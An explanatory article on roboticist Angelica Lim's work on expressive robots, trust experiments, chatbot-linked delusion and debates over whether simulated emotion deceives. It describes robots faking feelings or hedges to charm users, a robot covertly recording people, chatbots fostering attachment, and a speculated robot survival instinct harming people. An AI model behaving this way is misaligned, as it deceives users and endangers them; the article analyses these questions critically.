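# Angelica Lim on humanlike robots and chatbots: attributed feelings, trust and deception

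## Who Angelica Lim is and how her public position developed

Angelica Lim is an American-Canadian roboticist and an associate professor of computing science at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia. She works in affective computing, the study and design of machines that recognise, express or model emotion. As a student in Japan, she built robots that played music with people. She later worked as an engineer in Paris, where she led work on the emotional behaviour of Pepper, a humanoid robot used in shops and homes. Her laboratory at Simon Fraser now studies how machines can interpret gesture, tone of voice and facial expression. Since 2025 she has also been studying delusion, including the false beliefs that some people develop during heavy chatbot use.

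These interests share a concern with anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits such as feelings, intentions or a mind to something that is not human. People do this readily, and designers can encourage it with expressive cues, which are features of a machine's gaze, voice, wording or movement that people read as signs of emotion or thought. For most of her career Lim has argued that machines need more of these cues. She now also warns that people can grow attached to machines that have them, and that some chatbot users have suffered serious harm. Whether the two positions are consistent depends a good deal on what she said and when, and there is little public record of that.

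### Training and career

Lim earned a bachelor's degree in computing science at Simon Fraser in 2008, then a master's (2012) and a doctorate in informatics (2014) at Kyoto University, according to Simon Fraser University's *Angelica Lim*. One of her first robots was an autonomous underwater vehicle. In Kyoto she turned to robots that play music. A robot that accompanies a human player has to follow how the person plays as well as the score. 33rd Square's *Anjelica Lim On Designing User-Friendly Robots* (2012) reports that her music-playing robot won an entertainment-robotics award in 2010 at IROS, a major robotics conference.

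Lim's thesis work and papers dealt with musical performance, body language and speech patterns as ways for robots and people to communicate, according to Terranova's June 2014 profile in the hobbyists' magazine *Make:*, *Angelica Lim Works at the Intersection of Functional and Social Robots*. According to Robohub's *Angelica Lim*, she modelled emotion by combining neuroscience, machine learning and developmental psychology. In 2015 she and Hiroshi Okuno, whose Kyoto laboratory she had worked in, published a model of how a robot might acquire empathy.

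By then she was at Aldebaran Robotics, the Paris company, later renamed SoftBank Robotics, that made the small humanoid NAO and the larger Pepper. SAPIENS's *The Rise of Emotional Robots* reports that the company presented Pepper as a "genuine day-to-day companion" whose chief quality was its ability to perceive emotion. Pepper used cameras and sensors to pick up a person's facial expression, tone of voice, movements and gaze, and reacted by talking, gesturing or dancing on its wheels.

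Descriptions of Lim's job there differ a little. Simon Fraser University's *The Robots with Social Intelligence and Empathy (ROSIE) Lab* describes her as leading the "Emotion and Expressivity teams" for Pepper. WWEST's *Episode 29*, a podcast from a programme for women in engineering and science, credits her with four years as a software engineering manager and with leading the "emotion recognition team". A recognition system labels a face or voice, while an expression system chooses the robot's pitch, posture or gestures. The university's description covers both. A speaker biography from those years by the conference organiser FITC said that over 20,000 of the company's humanoids were in use in more than 60 countries. Probably few academic roboticists have seen the public react to robots on that scale.

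By October 2017 Lim was back at Simon Fraser as an assistant professor. She named her laboratory ROSIE, for Robots with Social Intelligence and Empathy, after the housekeeping robot in the 1960s cartoon *The Jetsons*. Simon Fraser University's *Robots with Social Intelligence and Empathy (ROSIE) Lab* lists the lab's research questions: whether a robot could understand all the different meanings of a smile, how emotions differ between cultures, how dealing with a robot differs from dealing with a smartphone or a person, and what would happen if a robot had a very long memory.

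In 2025 CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, made Lim a Canada CIFAR AI Chair (CIFAR, *Angelica Lim*). The chairs fund researchers under Canada's national AI strategy, and Lim holds hers through Amii, an AI institute in Alberta. She told Brooks (2026, *How Angelica Lim is building robots that understand us*) that the chair lets her start on an idea in AI safety without first worrying about a grant application.

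### Trust and empathy as technical terms

Lim's public statements lean on two everyday words, trust and empathy, that researchers use more narrowly.

Trust in a machine is appropriate when people rely on it as much as its reliability at the task warrants. Suppose a kitchen robot handles cups well but hot pans badly. Someone who lets it lay the table but keeps it away from the stove trusts it appropriately. Someone who never switches it on trusts it too little, and someone who hands it a pan of hot oil because it has a friendly voice trusts it too much. Persuading people to trust the robot more would help only the person who never uses it.

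Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person feels. Affective empathy is having a feeling in response, such as sadness at a friend's grief. People usually have both, but a swindler may accurately recognise a victim's loneliness and feel nothing about it. A program that labels a frown as sadness performs a crude version of cognitive empathy and need not feel anything. UNSW's *Truly Empathic Robots will be a Long Time Coming* (2015), an opinion piece prompted by Pepper, asked whether AI was ever likely to understand and respond to human experience "in a genuine manner".

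In 2026, Lim made a somewhat different distinction, between emotional intelligence, which is skill at reading and handling emotion, and empathy, by which she means compassion that puts the human first. Empathy in this sense includes concern for the other person's needs. Neither cognitive nor affective empathy guarantees that concern, since a person can feel another's distress keenly and still do nothing useful about it.

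### From trust to delusion

In *On Designing User-Friendly Robots* (2012), a TEDxKyoto talk she gave as a doctoral student, Lim described what the organisers called the "empathetic and emotional potential" of robots. According to Terranova's second-hand account, Lim argued that trust was the thing missing from robots in the home. She saw many robots that did useful work and many that danced, sang or entertained, but very few that were both functional and social.

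Trust here seems to mean being willing to have a robot in the house at all. Terranova describes Lim's aim as improving the reputation of robots and making them more approachable and humanlike. When erco (2012), in *TED Talk*, shared the recording on an electronics forum, another member granted that she had "a point about inadvertently appearing threatening". Making a robot friendlier is sensible if it works well but frightens people. Neither Terranova nor the forum members mention friendly robots that work badly.

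By 2014 her emphasis had moved to empathy. That May she published advice on making robots expressive through eyes, voice and motion, which is listed in Make:'s *Angelica Lim, Ph.D*. She planned a second talk, "Robots, Emotions and Empathy", for TEDx Kuala Lumpur in August. The most detailed written account of the talk is Knowt's *Angelica Lim*, a set of anonymous student notes that deserve little weight. According to the notes, Lim wants robots to do more than perform tasks, particularly in elderly care, distinguishes cognitive from affective empathy, and holds that compassion and empathy remain the foundation of morality whatever rules people write for robots.

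The notes also list four ingredients of empathy: the mirror neuron system, the somatosensory cortex, the insula (a region of the brain that links bodily sensation with emotion) and motherese, the exaggerated speech that adults use with infants. The same four appear in the title of Lim and Okuno's 2015 paper, so the note-taker may have copied from the paper, or the talk may have previewed it. The talk's general theme is more certain, because the Malaysian radio station BFM (2014) also interviewed her that November about whether people can create empathy in robots and how close they were to a robot nanny.

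Lim was expressing her doubts publicly by October 2017, earlier than her recent work might suggest. That month she took part in Science Friday's *Science Goes To The Movies* (2017), a radio discussion of *Blade Runner 2049*, a film whose detective is an artificial human. The host asked whether it was good that the detective knows what he is. "Absolutely," Lim answered, adding that robots should know that they are robots and that people should know it too. She cited the UK Principles of Robotics, a set of rules under which people should be able to identify any robot as a robot. She reasoned that a robot can work around the clock and copy its memory to the cloud, so people should not assume that it is vulnerable in the way a person is.

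She also worried about attachment. In the film, a holographic companion moves her memories from the cloud to a single memory stick, and the audience immediately cares more about her because she can now be lost. Lim asked whether it is acceptable to have objects people are so attached to that they would risk their lives for them, and left it as "a big ethical question". She described the companion's advertising slogan, which promises to tell customers what they want to hear, as "a kind of super empathy". She thought nobody could build such a thing yet. Chatbots at the time could fool some people for a few minutes, but not through twenty minutes of conversation.

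Lim still supported expressive machines. When Forbes named her one of five people building the future of AI, she told Simon Fraser University that putting humanity into technology would take people off the path to becoming "isolated phone drones" (*Forbes names computing science professor one of five people building our AI*, 2018). She developed this idea in an essay on Canadian Filipino Net (2026), where it is dated 19 April 2026.

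Lim almost certainly wrote the piece before that date, and the evidence fits early 2019. She calls Amazon's Alexa a top product "last Christmas" and invites applications to Invent the Future, a summer AI course for girls in grades 10 and 11 that she had launched "last year". The course already existed in June 2018, when WWEST (2018) released its podcast with a link to it. The author note mentions the Forbes listing, which the university announced on 29 November 2018, and gives her rank as assistant professor, although she was an associate professor by February 2026. The later date is probably the date the page was viewed, which the site prints at the top of its pages.

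In the essay, Lim argued that flat-voiced assistants may train their users. Alexa, Siri and Google's assistant spoke in the same monotone, gave users only a few seconds to finish a sentence, and could not interpret a giggle or a grunt. If children learn to interact this way, she asked, will they become like robots? Her remedy was affective computing, which she explained as translating what psychologists know about emotions, feelings and moods into algorithms. She cited no study of children and posed the danger as a question, so it is best read as a conjecture.

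Lim was writing in 2019 about devices with hardly any expression. If the essay dated from April 2026, she would have been calling for more expressive assistants two months after telling Brooks that ChatGPT had shown "too much empathy". She did repeat part of the essay's argument to Brooks, saying that machines should learn how people naturally communicate so that people need not adapt to the technology.

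Lim's change of direction in 2025 first appeared in her posts on the social network Bluesky. In June Lim (2025) announced a sabbatical to study the brain, especially the neural mechanisms behind affect and theory of mind (the capacity to attribute beliefs and intentions to others) and how they break down in psychosis, hallucinations and delusions. That autumn she took a neuroscience course and read Daniel Nettle's *Strong Imagination* on the advice of a colleague who works on schizophrenia. One post was about pain asymbolia, a condition caused by damage to the insula, in which patients can judge how intense a pain is but have no emotional reaction to it. In another she recommended a study from Agnieszka Wykowska's group, in which brain activity at rest predicted whether a person would treat a robot as an intentional agent or as a mechanical artefact. If that result holds, some of the response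 that a designer might attribute to a robot's eyes or voice comes from a disposition the observer already had.

In November she returned to the subject of attachment, sharing estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis, mania or heightened emotional attachment. She asked whether any of her followers was an expert on love, because she found a possible link between infatuation and psychosis "compelling". She had also praised ChatGPT two months earlier for its personalised recommendations in unusual situations.

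By February 2026 she was telling Brooks about a proposal to study what happens in the brain when someone interacts with an AI, to give policymakers evidence. A trainee project at Simon Fraser appears to be part of the same effort. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Delusional Belief Formation during Interactions with AI*, Stanley plans to study how a chatbot's "affective richness" may briefly alter human perception. The project will combine short behavioural studies, computational modelling and magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Stanley does not name Lim, so the connection is inferred from the subject and the university. If it is right, the suspected cause is similar to the expressiveness that Lim spent years teaching robots to produce.

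The stages overlap, since Lim was asking about attachment, and insisting that people know when they are dealing with a robot, nearly eight years before the sabbatical. In 2025 she added delusion as a new subject. She had earlier used models from neuroscience to build robots, and she now turned to neuroscience to study the people who use them.

### The public record

The best evidence of what Lim thinks comes from the few sources that give her own words at some length: the essay, the interview with Brooks, and the transcripts of the 2017 broadcast and the WWEST podcast. However, Brooks conducted the interview for CIFAR, which had just appointed Lim to her chair, and asked friendly questions. Brooks did not ask, for instance, whether Pepper had encouraged the kind of attachment that Lim now worries about.

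Lim's Bluesky posts are also first-hand, but they are only a sentence or two long. Many only share other people's work, and she may not endorse the estimates she passes on. Her Kyoto TEDx talk went online as a video, but no transcript of either of her two TEDx talks seems to be available. Evidence of her views in 2012 and 2014 therefore comes mostly from Terranova's summary, and much less from a sentence from the organisers and the student notes.

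Lim may have limited the number of such talks herself. In *Angelica Lim*, an undated statement for a network of academics who try to fly less, she wrote that she had begun declining invitations to speak abroad after a calculator showed that flights contributed far more to her carbon footprint than everything else combined. She added that videos and online articles reach far more people than in-person talks.

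Her research papers are the firmest sources, but they address narrower questions. The five that CIFAR singles out cover the model of empathy, gestures to accompany speech, a robot voice that adapts to its surroundings, the recognition of emotion from context, and how people hear words in a first or second language. None of the five is about attachment or delusion. Lim has published results on expressive machines, but when she spoke to Brooks about chatbots and psychosis, she was still drafting the proposal for her study.

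## Lim's case for expressive robots, and what trust experiments show

Lim's May 2014 article for Make, "10 Ways to Make Your Robot More Humanlike", gives practical advice on expressive robots. She starts from the idea that a robot does not have to look human to seem humanlike. Disney's animators had spent decades giving emotion to animals, objects and machines, and Lim thought a hobbyist could get some of the same effect with simple programming. She recommends her techniques because they make a robot seem more natural, thoughtful or likeable. Two years earlier she had named trust as what was missing from home robots, but she does not mention it in the article. Experimenters have since tested parts of a separate question, whether people rely on such robots to the right degree.

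### The ten techniques

Lim's first three techniques are for robots with a head or eyes. A robot should blink at a believable rate. People average about 17 blinks a minute, rising to 26 in conversation and falling to 4.5 when they read. The eyes should open slightly more slowly than they close. Part of her evidence is Haley Joel Osment's performance as the uncanny robot boy in *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, in which he deliberately didn't blink.

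A robot should also avoid staring. Lim cited research in which a robot that sometimes looked away seemed more intentional, thoughtful and creative. She suggested that it look up when thinking, look away now and then while speaking, look away between phrases to show it has not finished, and look at the other person when it is their turn. When the robot turns its head, it should blink and dip its head slightly halfway through, because animators use arcs to make movements look natural.

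The next three are for robots that talk. Lim recommended hedges, such as "maybe", "probably" and "I think", and fillers, such as "well" and "um", because they make robots more likeable. She counted five hedges and fillers in one remark by Samantha, the artificially intelligent operating system in the film *Her*. The robot's tone of voice should match its words. It should also express feelings, opinions and preferences, much as a scriptwriter gives a character likes, dislikes and a past. Lim's example was again Samantha, who picks her own name because she likes the sound of it.

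Lim borrowed the principle of anticipation from animators, so that a robot moves back a little before going forward and down before going up, as a ballerina bends her knees before a leap. A pointing gesture should start at the shoulder and finish at the fingers. A robot without a face can still convey emotion through motion, with large, regular movements for happiness, small, slow ones for sadness, jerky retreats for fear and large, abrupt movements for anger. Her last technique is to add randomness to wording, timing and gaze. She admitted that this was counter-intuitive after the work of making a controller accurate, but said it had been shown to make computer systems seem more human.

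### What a user can learn from each cue

Lim grouped most of her techniques by whether the robot has eyes, a voice or a body that moves. Grouping them by what a person can learn from them is more useful for questions of trust, although this division is not Lim's.

Some of the cues make the robot's behaviour easier to predict. A person who sees it look away between phrases knows to wait, and one who sees its arm draw back has a moment to move away. Starting with the shoulder may help a little for the same reason. These cues work like a car's indicator, without anyone having to believe that the robot feels anything.

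Other cues suggest an inner life, such as stated feelings and preferences, verbal hedges, and the upward look of a robot that is supposedly thinking. Samantha's fondness for her name does not help anyone guess what she will do next. A fearful movement may also only suggest a feeling, but it gives a useful warning if the robot shrinks back only when it has detected a hazard. Blinks and head dips mostly make a machine look alive.

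Randomness can make a robot harder to predict. Lim closed her list by asking, "what if your robot never acted the same way twice?" Having several ways to say yes is appealing, but unpredictable movement is alarming in a robot carrying hot oil.

Lim's example for tone of voice was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which tells an astronaut that it is sorry but cannot do what he asks. She thought the line sounds creepy partly because the voice does not match the words. HAL sounds closer to enjoyment than to the sadness of an apology, going by acoustic measurements in a paper she cited. She warned that speech software with a happy default voice could make any robot's apology seem insincere.

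This is good advice for a robot that has dropped a cup. But HAL is refusing to let the astronaut back into the ship, and the wrong tone gives the audience a fair idea of the danger. A sadder voice would have made the apology more convincing without making HAL any safer. Whether or not such a display is deceptive, matching the voice to the words helps a listener only when the words are true.

### Hedges that inform and hedges that charm

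Hedging can serve two different aims. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and says "maybe" in 30 of its answers. If its designer scatters the word at random, about 21 of the 30 hedged answers will be right, and so will about 49 of the other 70. Both groups are 70% accurate, so the user learns nothing from the "maybe".

Now suppose the assistant hedges just as often, but mostly where it is likely to be wrong, so that only 12 of the 30 hedged answers (40%) are right. The other 58 correct answers are among the 70 plain ones, so about 83% of those are right. The assistant is no more accurate overall, but a user with time to check 30 answers could check the hedged ones and catch 18 of the 30 mistakes, compared with about nine if the hedges were random.

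Lim recommended hedges for likeability, and hedges placed at random might work just as well for that. According to *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics* (Carli and Najjar, 2021), some designers of physical robots similarly make them act doubtful or hesitate before a task, because people find this behaviour human. Users who take the hesitation for real uncertainty will check work that needs no checking, and if they find out that it means nothing, they may ignore it later when it does reflect uncertainty.

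Carli and Najjar also distinguish trust, an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, a property of the machine. They think researchers should ask how much trust suits a given purpose, whereas many now ask only how to increase it. On that view, higher trust in an expressive robot does not necessarily support Lim's case.

### Emotional robots and unease

An early result went against the idea that emotion builds trust. In *The Emotional Dilemma* (2023), Becker, Rueda and colleagues had people play a coin entrustment game with a humanoid robot. In each of 16 rounds, the player and the robot secretly entrusted between one and ten coins to each other. Each then chose whether to keep the other's coins or return them, and returned coins paid their owner double. One version of the robot reacted to the player's choice with happy or sad faces, gestures and exclamations such as "Hooray!" and "Owww".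 The other reported the same choices neutrally.

The analysis covered 41 people, 20 with the emotional robot and 21 with the neutral one. On average, players entrusted 6.88 coins to the neutral robot and 6.38 to the emotional one. They returned the neutral robot's coins in 82% of rounds and the emotional robot's in 71%. Players facing the emotional robot also reported more anxiety, and Becker and colleagues suggest that its humanlike behaviour made its strategy seem less predictable.

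Both versions returned the player's coins in every round except the eighth, so they deserved a good deal of trust. If the emotional display had any effect, it moved people further from appropriate trust by making them too cautious. But half a coin is a small difference, and probably less certain than it looks. The published significance levels seem to make sense only if each of the roughly 650 rounds counts as a separate observation, but a cautious player is likely to be cautious in all 16 of their rounds.

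Studies disagree on whether the uncanny valley, a proposed dip in people's liking for machines that look almost but not quite human, reduces trust. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of the effect and trust. Many reported that eeriness undermines trust, others found no significant effect, and several failed to produce the valley at all. Most used still images or hypothetical scenarios, and most relied on self-reported trust.

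Alipour and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which participants reported more trust in an adviser that looked more human, but decided whether to take its advice based on the quality of the advice. People can evidently say they trust a machine more without relying on it more than the quality of its advice justifies.

People may sometimes rate a robot as trustworthy largely because they find it charming. Rogel, Yadollahi and Laban (2026), in *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots*, showed 100 people ten clips, each about ten seconds long, of Reachy Mini, a desktop robot with a movable head and antennae but no facial expressions. Viewers named the exact emotion 30.5% of the time. They recognised anger in 82% of cases and love in 1%, so Lim's advice to convey emotion through motion evidently works much better for some emotions than for others. The more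 positive an expression seemed, the more likeable and trustworthy viewers rated the robot, although it had only moved and made noises.

Expressive behaviour does not always lead people to trust a robot. Observers at a live demonstration reported in *ExpressMM* (2026) found a mobile robot's behaviour expressive and appropriate, but their ratings of safety and comfort were about neutral, and they had reservations about trusting it to hold objects safely.

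### Encouragement, apology and failure

The largest effect in favour of expression comes from a small pilot. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 29 people work with a talking robot to find out who had stolen a fictional laboratory robot and where it was. A responsive version offered encouragement, acknowledged frustration and volunteered help, while a neutral version mostly answered questions. On a 100-point scale, trust averaged 67 for the responsive robot and 39 for the neutral one. Task accuracy was 66% with the responsive robot and 60% with the neutral one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

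Those figures leave out five sessions in which speech recognition mostly failed. With all 29 sessions included, the estimated advantage in trust falls from about 15 points to seven, and it could be zero. The responsive robot also gave helpful guidance more often than the neutral one (in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68%), so some of the extra trust may have been deserved.

The puzzles could have tested whether participants adjusted their trust to what the robot knew, but Heron and Lau measured trust only once, with a questionnaire at the end. The robot knew the thief's identity and could answer every yes-or-no question about it, but it could not see the technical logs that pointed to the missing robot's location. Someone with appropriate trust would have relied on the robot for the first puzzle and been warier of it in the second.

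Robot apologies are a practical case of the HAL problem. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues had 30 students work with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks and counted stock. When the robot succeeded at a delivery and displayed a glad face, average trust was 76.5 out of 100. It fell to 57.0 when the robot failed, then rose to 65.6 after the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. This display coincided with a recovery of 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task.

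Everyone who saw the robot fail also saw it apologize, so part of the recovery may have come from the passage of time or from answering the same questions again. After the delivery task, ratings of the robot's warmth returned to the high 70s, while ratings of its competence reached only the low 60s. Participants seem to have partly distinguished between how pleasant the robot was and how capable it was. Still, their overall trust rose even though the robot had given them no new evidence that it would do better next time.

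Speech alone may hide a robot's faults. In the first of two experiments in *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022), a talking robot's faulty behaviour did not significantly lower people's trust. In the second, the robot was silent, and its faults did lower trust. Finding a significant effect in only one experiment is weak evidence that the two effects differ. If they do, people kept trusting the talking robot when its faults should have lowered their trust.

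### Voices from Lim's own laboratory

Lim's group has tested expressive speech, but not its effect on trust. *EmojiVoice* (Tuttösí, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), with Lim as last author, describes a speech system in which an emoji sets the tone of each phrase. The team had 24 people listen to Pepper or a newer robot, Miroka, speaking in three voices: one flat, one consistently pleasant, and one that changed its expression from phrase to phrase.

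The ratings depended heavily on the robot's task. When it helped someone with a coffee machine, listeners rated the pleasant voice 6.96 out of ten for suitability, the changeable voice 5.25 and the flat voice 4.54. One complained that the changeable voice was "a bit sassy", like a robot passing judgement. When the robot told a fairy tale, the changeable voice scored highest, at 6.08, and most listeners preferred it. Everyone heard the voices in the same order, which may have affected the ratings, and the coffee-machine script called for emotions such as anger that hardly suit the job.

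These results partly support the complaint about monotone assistants in Lim's earlier essay. People wanted an assistant to sound warmer than a flat voice, but they did not want the most expressive voice available. A separate trial, in which eight people made up stories with the system, also supported her point about HAL. When the system said in a laughing voice that a princess had fallen deeper into addiction, one participant found it funny but "really inappropriate".

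More recently, the laboratory has studied how people behave in these interactions. In *How Neurotypical and Autistic Children Interact Nonverbally with Anthropomorphic Agents*, Zhang, Burkanova and colleagues (2026) recorded 141 different nonverbal behaviours that children directed at virtual characters. They wanted to learn what a robot should respond to, which is a different problem from how far a child should trust it.

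### When expression improves appropriate trust

To test whether people's trust in a machine is appropriate, an experimenter has to vary the machine's reliability and see whether trust changes with it. In *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*, Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022) did this online with a partner that gave 12 correct answers, then 12 wrong ones, then 12 correct ones. Some participants believed the partner was an AI, some a human and some a social robot. Among the 156 people analysed, initial trust in the robot fell between trust in the AI and trust in the human, although only the gap between AI and human was statistically clear. The researchers hope that a humanlike body might restrain both excessive and insufficient trust. But the robot was only a still picture, so the experiment provides little evidence about gaze, voice or movement.

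Movement can at least make uncertainty visible. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) showed 55 people animations of a robot arm approaching an object in four styles. Choosing from six answers, 47 recognised the confident movement, 38 the fearful one, 34 the hesitant one and 29 the curious one. Adding retreats made the arm look more hesitant to 54 of the 55. The fearful version combined an abrupt retreat with a shiver, which is close to what Lim recommended 12 years earlier. But the researchers scripted every movement, so the movements didn't reflect any real uncertainty, and the participants didn't have to decide whether to rely on the arm.

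Earlier work by Hough and Schlangen comes closer to the useful kind of hedge. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026) reports that they found observers could infer a robot's uncertainty more reliably when its designers had made it show that uncertainty through its actions.

The experiments suggest that a robot's expressions can help users trust it appropriately when they change with something users need to know, such as the robot's next move or its chance of being wrong, and when users can read the change. Lim's rules for gaze and anticipation fit that description well, and her hedges could be made to fit it. Cheers, encouragement and sad faces mostly follow a script or the user's own behaviour. They can make people fonder of a robot or more uneasy about it, so reported trust may rise or fall even though the robot's reliability hasn't changed.

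None of these experiments fully carries out the test that the hedging example calls for, which would compare a machine whose hedges follow its real error rate with one that hedges equally often but at random, and count how many wrong answers people accept from each. If users liked both machines equally but caught more mistakes with the first, designers could have the likeability Lim wanted in 2014 and also give people a reason to pay attention to the hedges.

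## Whether a machine that simulates emotion deceives people

A robot can sound sad when nothing inside it has changed. In Kyoto, Lim tried to give the sad voice something to refer to by building a robot with Okuno that learned to connect happy and sad voices with the state of its own battery and motors. Such a robot may still deceive people, depending on what they take its voice to mean. Philosophers disagree about how much it matters if people mistakenly believe a robot has feelings.

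### How the robot learns to express distress

Lim and Okuno called the robot MEI, short for multimodal emotional intelligence. In the model, readings from the robot's hardware count as its feelings. Lim took the idea from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who defines feelings as expressions of flourishing or distress in mind and body. In Robohub's *Robots grow up* (2016), she proposed that a robot flourishes when its battery, motors and other parts work properly and its core temperature is normal. It is in distress when something is wrong, such as a hot motor, a low battery or a noise too loud for its microphones. She compared such distress with a newborn's hunger or wet diaper.

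The robot also needs a way to compare voices with movements. In *The MEI Robot*, Lim and Okuno (2014) measured both by speed, intensity, irregularity and extent. A murmured "poor robot" scores low on speed and intensity, and the robot can turn those scores into a slow gesture or a sluggish walk. It can therefore express through movement what it has learned only from voices.

Training links these measures to the hardware. A human caregiver speaks to the robot in motherese, comforting it when it is in distress and praising it when all is well. The robot matches the dynamics of the caregiver's voice with its own voice and movements while training a statistical model of which vocal qualities accompany each physical state. People sound rather sad when they comfort a baby and happy when they praise one, so the robot comes to associate sad voices with distress and happy voices with flourishing.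 In the 2015 model of empathy, the matching plays the role of the mirror neuron system, and the link between bodily state and expression plays that of the insula.

The association works in both directions. When the robot hears a stranger's sad voice, it connects the voice with its own low-battery state, which is the model's version of empathy. When its battery is low, it can show this by speaking and moving slowly. But if its caregivers scold it whenever it is in distress, Lim wrote, it will later express distress in the intense, aggressive way that people associate with anger.

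According to Waseda University's *Multimodal Emotional Intelligence for Robots inspired by Infant Development* (2014), the abstract of a talk by Lim, the trained robot associated new happy voices with flourishing 90% of the time and new sad voices with distress 84% of the time. After training with the voices people use to get a baby's attention or to forbid something, it could also recognise fear and, to some extent, anger. In separate tests, a model trained only on voices recognised happiness, sadness and fear in how people walked, and users found that the robot reliably expressed happiness and sadness.

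Lim and Okuno (2015) took their results in *Developing Robot Emotions through Interaction with Caregivers* as evidence that people learn emotional behaviour through experience. The results show that a robot can learn this way, but infants may learn differently.

None of these tests could detect a feeling. If Lim had replaced the battery reading with a switch marked A and B, and flipped it by hand while the caregivers talked, the robot would presumably have sorted the voices just as accurately. The battery matters later, when the robot starts to walk slowly and its owner can tell it needs charging.

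### Lim on fake and authentic empathy

Lim was fairly modest about the robot at first, calling it a proof of concept in 2014. In her 2016 essay she drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought that engineers could program a robot to fake love. He thought real love might emerge from many competing low-level processes in a machine built more like a nervous system, but that building one would be "beyond hard". Lim wrote that her research followed the emergent approach, since her robot learned from experience and had no fixed rules for emotion. That seems a little generous, because although MEI learned how to express distress, its designers had decided in advance that a low battery counts as distress.

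Lim dealt with pretence most directly in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, a chapter written with Nilay Yalçin, a colleague at Simon Fraser (Lim and Yalçin, 2026). They imagine a robot that says it is sorry about someone's bad day, and a person who asks whether it really feels sorry. They note that people can consider fake emotion manipulative in one another, and that the theorist Sherry Turkle strongly opposes machines with an emotional façade, but they do not say whether they agree with her. Lim does not seem to have said anywhere else whether expressive robots deceive people, so any verdict on MEI or Pepper is an inference from how the robots work, not her view.

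Later in the chapter, Lim and Yalçin discuss what would make a robot's empathy authentic. They compare it to a theme-park castle, which may have all the right towers and parapets but would be more convincing if skilled artisans had built it with 18th-century techniques. By analogy, authentic empathy needs to have the essential features of human empathy and to develop in a similar way.

Lim and Yalçin apply the idea to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low. Few people would say that it feels bad about its battery. Lim and Yalçin suggest adding an artificial insula, a central hub that rates the robot's conditions as good or bad. The hub would rate both a low battery and getting stuck as bad and turn on the same red light for each, and the robot might slow down to save energy, as a tired dog lies down. They concede that a pre-programmed table of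 bad states and responses would presumably still not be real feeling. They describe the earlier Kyoto robot as a basic version of a "feeling" robot, with "feeling" in quotation marks.

"Today's robots lack feelings," Damasio and Kingston Man wrote in a paper quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019). They thought robots did not represent their internal states in a way that would let them experience those states. Their remedy, which resembles Lim's, was to build machines that regulate themselves to stay within safe limits, but they proposed this as future work.

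Lim and Yalçin say that a robot with the right upbringing may be *perceived* as having a deeper capacity for feeling. That perception is more accurate if the robot does feel something, but if it feels nothing, its convincing life story makes people more likely to believe wrongly that it does. In the castle analogy, a visitor is similarly more likely to mistake a replica for a real castle if it is well built.

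Lim and Yalçin do not think that real feeling would be an easy solution either. A robot that could really feel sorry might have to be able to feel pain, and building it might be like inflicting pain on it. It might also acquire a survival instinct and try to remove the sources of its pain, possibly including the people who came to it for empathy. They leave the choice open and ask designers to weigh the drawbacks.

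In earlier interviews Lim was more interested in the audience. She told Nautilus' *Artificial Emotions* (2013) that she wanted to know how people detect emotion in things like music or a puppy jumping around, since a sad piece of music has nothing intrinsically sad about it. The journalist, not Lim, writes that her small robot Naoki does not enjoy the music it plays. When SoftBank unveiled Pepper, chief executive Masayoshi Son spoke of giving a robot "heart". Terranova quotes Lim comparing robots to television or a game console, where the story and the connection with the viewer matter most.

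If a robot's emotions are a kind of story, they need not deceive anyone, since people can cry at a film and know that the actor is fine. But viewers know that they are watching fiction, while a shopper greeted by Pepper might not realize that the robot's emotions are simulated.

### What counts as deception

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), classifies robotic deception by what the false signal is about. In external state deception, a robot misleads people about the world, for instance by saying a hot pan is cool. In superficial state deception, it suggests it has a feeling or capacity it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals a capacity it has. Danaher's example is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while still recording them with a concealed camera.

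He thinks hidden state deception is the most worrying kind and calls it a form of betrayal. He thinks superficial state deception, which critics of emotional robots usually have in mind, is mostly not deception. His argument rests on ethical behaviourism, roughly the view that outward behaviour should guide how people treat others morally, because nobody can inspect another's feelings directly. He also discusses Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, who regard emotional cues as ways for two parties to coordinate. On their account, a robot's smile is true or false according to how well it helps the two parties coordinate, whatever happens inside the robot.

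Turkle takes the opposite view. Danaher quotes her as saying that simulated thinking may be thinking, but "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". The philosopher Douglas Campbell, interviewed by Bartneck (2022) in *The Sad Robot*, gives a reason to distinguish feeling from behaviour. He imagines a super-stoic who feels terrible pain and fear but acts as if nothing were wrong. If such a person is possible, feeling must be more than behaviour. Campbell thinks a robot could one day feel emotions by processing information in the right way, but he doubts that any robot did at the time.

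The super-stoic does not quite refute Danaher, who can agree that behaviour does not always match feeling and still say that behaviour is the best available guide to it. That reply is weaker for robots than for people, because an engineer can read a robot's program to find out what its sad voice depends on, and nobody can check a friend's sadness that way. If the program just plays the voice every Tuesday at noon, the engineer has good evidence that it expresses nothing, however consistently sad the robot sounds.

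In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021), the roboticists Amanda and Noel Sharkey focus on the person who holds the false belief, and argue that someone can be deceived even if nobody intended to deceive them. Some philosophers disagree. The viceroy butterfly, for example, deceives birds with markings like those of the inedible monarch, although it intends nothing. Some people with dementia take an ordinary toy doll for a real baby, and even give up their beds so that it can sleep, although the toymaker never intended this. By the same reasoning, anyone who believes that a robot cares about them is deceived, even if its designers only meant to entertain.

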